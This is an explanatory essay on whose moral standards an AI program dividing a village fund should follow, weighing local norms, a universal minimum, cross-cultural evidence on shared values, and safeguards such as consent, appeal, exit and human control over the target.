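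The best argument for local standards is legitimacy. Villagers have to live with the results of a division, including the resentment of a neighbour who got less, and they know things about each other that outsiders don't, so it seems reasonable that they should choose the rule. Oliveira and colleagues offer a technical version of this view, proposing that AI should learn a community's values by observation, as a child does.

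But a child can grow up and reject what her parents taught her, while a program that copies the second village will pay its widows nothing. A relativist can't say that treating the widows this way is wrong. She also can't consistently object to outsiders who impose their own rule, because "leave other societies alone" is itself a standard for everyone.

Defenders of local standards have a stronger case if they appeal to self-government, arguing that communities have a right to run their own affairs and to make some mistakes, much as adults do. This avoids the contradiction, but it treats self-government as a universal value. The widow can then appeal to it too, since she also lives under the rule and may have had no say in it.

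### Rules from the centre

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, ask who has the power to set standards for everyone else. They use the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They also contrast a metropole, or centre of power, with a periphery that has to live with the centre's decisions. Both governments and technology companies can be metropoles.

A review of AI ethics guidelines found few from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. At the 2019 summit of the G20 group of large economies, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows that they thought ignored their interests. Companies have also tested systems abroad to avoid the rules at home. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there.

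Another of their cases is an American health programme that used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm relied on how much each patient's care cost, and it turned away Black patients at a higher rate than white patients. Its score was supposed to identify medical need, but it reflected health systems' priority of controlling costs.

Mohamed and colleagues want the centre to learn from the periphery and communities to have ways to contest and reverse a system. They chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often outside standards do harm. They also say more about who should decide than about what to do when a community decides unjustly. They do warn against dividing the world into "the West and the rest" and against "speaking for the oppressed". A government may reject a foreign standard to protect its people or to keep its power over them.

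### Relationships instead of shares

Some critics think it is a mistake to search for a correct share at all. Ubuntu, a philosophy from southern Africa that Mohamed and colleagues mention as a resource for AI, holds that a person is a person through other people. Someone judging the village fund by ubuntu would look at how a division affected relationships. An equal split that left two families enemies could be worse than an unequal one that both accepted after a long talk.

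*Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* (2024) argues that psychologists who look for common principles tend to neglect how moral ideas grow out of social life in a particular place. It doesn't deny that universal concepts such as justice matter outside the West.

The main objection is that harmony can depend on silence. If the widow complains that the family kept her share, she is the one who disturbs the peace. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who has developed a theory of ethics from ubuntu, replies that people in a good relationship share a way of life and also care about each other's welfare, so a peace that starves the widow fails his standard. That is a good philosophical reply, but it would be hard for a program to apply. As with *osotua*, the program would need to know how people relate to each other, and payment records don't contain that.

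### A minimum with room above it

A third position fixes a minimum for everyone and leaves the rest to each community. In the village fund, the programmers could guarantee each of the twelve villagers at least $m$ coins and then follow the village's own scoring rule $S$:

$$\max_x S(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \geq m \text{ for every villager } i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i = 1200$$

Here $x_i$ is what villager $i$ receives. The widow now gets $m$ coins even if everybody else would give her nothing.

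| Minimum per person | Coins the minimum uses | Coins left for the local rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 480 | 720 |
| 80 | 960 | 240 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 0 |

A shared minimum of 0 is the "many standards" position, and a minimum of 100 is a single standard of equal shares. People who favour a shared minimum may therefore still disagree widely about how high it should be.

Philosophers have suggested several ways to find a minimum. John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Muslim, a Christian and an atheist could all back the 40 coins without agreeing on why. Michael Walzer distinguished "thin" from "thick" morality. He recalled watching marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He could support them at once from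 another country, although it would not have been his place to tell them how to design their health service. Walzer thought societies start with full, thick moralities rather than building them up from a thin one, and that the thin morality they share becomes visible when people need it.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied similar ideas to AI in 2020. He argued that designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept on reflection. If designers built in the moral theory they themselves believe in, they would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He discussed three ways to find fair principles: looking for an overlapping consensus on human rights, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and combining people's views by voting or similar methods.

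Human rights are the obvious candidate for a shared minimum, but Johnson and colleagues note that critics accuse even the Universal Declaration of favouring Western liberal values. The history partly supports the critics, since most of Africa was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote, but delegates from China, Lebanon and India had a large part in the drafting.

In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise documents from several cultures. The model often changed the values in them, for example by presenting Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty. It preserved the values in UN and UNESCO documents better. They suggest that the careful wording of negotiated texts protects them, though the model may also have seen more text of this kind in training. Either way, preserving a text's values in a summary doesn't show that the text is acceptable to everyone.

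Rights also have different effects when a machine enforces them. In the 2022 forum discussion *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, one commenter proposed that AI should obey the relevant human authority within the limits of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another replied that human rights law is so weak in practice that enforcing it rigidly would be a drastic change.

### Seven values in sixty societies

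A shared minimum should be easier to find if societies already agree on some values. Curry and colleagues tested for such agreement. Their theory, Morality as Cooperation, treats morality as a set of solutions to recurring problems of living together. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

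The researchers took 60 societies from an archive of anthropologists' reports and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant. In 961 of the resulting 962 observations, people approved of the behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly can earn admiration as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk show people approving of respect for property.

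This is strong evidence against the idea that morals vary without limit. It may somewhat overstate the agreement, because the coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Curry and colleagues call the seven behaviours "plausible candidates" for universal rules. An article in TVOL (2018), a magazine about evolution, went further and claimed "a common core of universal moral principles".

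Fairness, the value that matters most for the village fund, has the least evidence. Curry and colleagues found it in only 17 paragraphs, from 9 of the 60 societies. The count is low largely because their definition was narrow, covering the division of a resource to settle or prevent a dispute but not ordinary sharing. At first, the third coder found fairness in 170 paragraphs and the two researchers found it in 59, with only 22 in common. The anthropologists also weren't looking for fairness, so its absence from their reports doesn't mean that people lacked it.

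In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value, such as "equal share" and "mediator" for fairness. They checked the results against the human coding of the original 60 societies.

| Value | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, computer | All 256, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
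| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

(For bravery, the computer's list also included words about generosity.)

The computer found fairness in almost four times as many of the 60 societies as the human coders did. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates how common the values are. But they argue that it probably does so equally everywhere, so the values should be about as common in the other 196 societies as in the first 60. That is plausible, but counting words can't distinguish praise from blame, so the larger study can't confirm the smaller study's most striking result, that people nearly always approve of these values.

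A minimum made from these seven values would also look unlike a list of human rights. The coding rules for the first study count revenge for a relative's death as helping family, and favouring one's own members as helping the group. If wide agreement were enough to justify a rule, anthropological evidence could justify a controller that paid the chief's relatives first.

### Agreeing on values and disagreeing on weights

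Suppose two villages both believe that a fund should reward work and relieve need. Two households share 1,200 coins. The first did three quarters of the digging on the ditch, and the second has three quarters of the need. If a village gives work a weight of $w$ and need the rest, the first household's share is

$$0.75w + 0.25(1 - w)$$

The first household receives 780 coins in a village that sets $w$ at 0.8 and 420 coins in one that sets it at 0.2. A researcher who recorded only whether people approve of rewarding work and relieving need would find no difference between the two villages.

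Curry and colleagues could record whether a value was present, but not how strongly people held it or which value took priority when two conflicted. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others.

In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong doubts that any theory can give a single correct answer to every such conflict. Even one tradition can contain both answers. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

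Self-interest makes agreement on weights even harder. In another comment on the study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the money by work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer, though both could sincerely say that they valued fairness.

### Who speaks for the community

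Local calibration requires someone to say what the local standard is. Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, argued in the 1990s that when a state grants rights to a cultural group, it often strengthens the older men who speak for the group. Much of a culture's control over women happens at home, where outsiders rarely see it. She wanted women, especially young women, to take full part in any negotiation over group rights. Some critics replied that she underestimated how many women defend their traditions for reasons of their own, but that is also a reason to ask women, as she proposed.

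Researchers can't settle such questions with the anthropological archive. Alfano and colleagues point out that it describes whole societies, so researchers can't use it to compare men with women, rich with poor or majorities with minorities. A record that "the villagers" give widows nothing may only reflect what the widows' brothers-in-law told a visitor. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either, because a majority can outvote the widows every year.

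Even small groups have such conflicts. The forum post that started the discussion about human rights describes a hypothetical household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The parents probably bought the robot and give most of the orders, but the grandparent may depend on it most.

### Labels and changing norms

People also belong to more than one community, as Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) note in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*. A woman might farm in the village, work for wages in town and attend a church with members in both. If a program assigns her to one culture, that choice determines which of her obligations it counts.

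There may be better ways to group people. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, had a program infer people's values from their judgments and sort the people into clusters. The clusters predicted judgments far better than demographic groups of the same size. But people in a cluster may never have met, and they can't hold a meeting or answer for a decision, as a village can even when its members disagree.

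Cultural labels can do lasting damage when outsiders decide what they mean. Mihalcea and colleagues describe a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, because of his importance in the country's history. A controller could make a similar mistake if it treated every Maasai herder as an *osotua* partner. It would turn down a man who wanted an ordinary loan under the rules of *esile*. If he then learned to plead need instead, the records would seem to confirm that Maasai herders only want gifts.

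Johnson and colleagues also worry that building today's norms into systems could hold back moral change. Norms often change because a few people break them and others follow. Suppose a few families in a village begin leaving land to their daughters. A controller with a target from ten years ago would treat this as an error and compensate the sons, which would discourage the new practice when it was most fragile. A universal standard can go out of date too. But some changes are for the worse, and a minimum is supposed to resist those, so it makes sense to fix the minimum more firmly than the local target above it.

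### Safeguards

The programmers may be wrong whichever position they take, so the villagers need ways to stop or correct the program. Most of the following safeguards are only proposals, and nobody has yet shown how well they would work together in a fund like this one.

The programmers should get the villagers' consent before the first payment. They could show villagers a list of what each household would have received last year, since few people can judge a Gini coefficient. They could ask for consent from men and women separately, and from poor and rich households separately, to see whether one group approves while another refuses. Consent means little if the only alternative is no fund, so the villagers should also be able to keep their old method and still get the money.

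**Appeal** requires a reason for each payment and a person with the power to change the payment. Some appeals will be about facts, such as a father falling ill after the last survey, and a clerk can update the record. Others will be about the rule. If ten households complain that the program ignores illness, the village should reconsider the target as well as correct the ten payments.

**Exit** lets a household take its share and leave the scheme. The threat of leaving gives programmers a reason to listen, but it works best for people who have somewhere else to go. Okin made this point about women, who may lose their home and relatives if they leave a group. If the households that contribute most can leave freely, little may be left for those that stay.

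An expiry date would force the villagers to decide whether to keep the target, which could lapse after two years unless they renew it. If the old rule continues when they fail to agree, the people it favours can keep it by staying away from the meeting. The program could instead pay only the minimum of 40 coins each and hold the other 720 until the village decides. That would give nearly everyone a reason to turn up, although waiting would be hardest for the poorest.

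**Human decision over the target** means the program may calculate payments but may not change the target. A committee can still approve whatever the program suggests, so the program should show the payments under several targets without recommending one. The programmers should also publish who chose the target, when, and whom they consulted.

The villagers may not trust a committee either. In Vasilika, a Greek village described in the anthropological archive, people assumed that nobody, not even a brother, could be impartial when his own interests were at stake, so they drew lots to prevent favouritism. A village with similar doubts could choose its committee members by lot.
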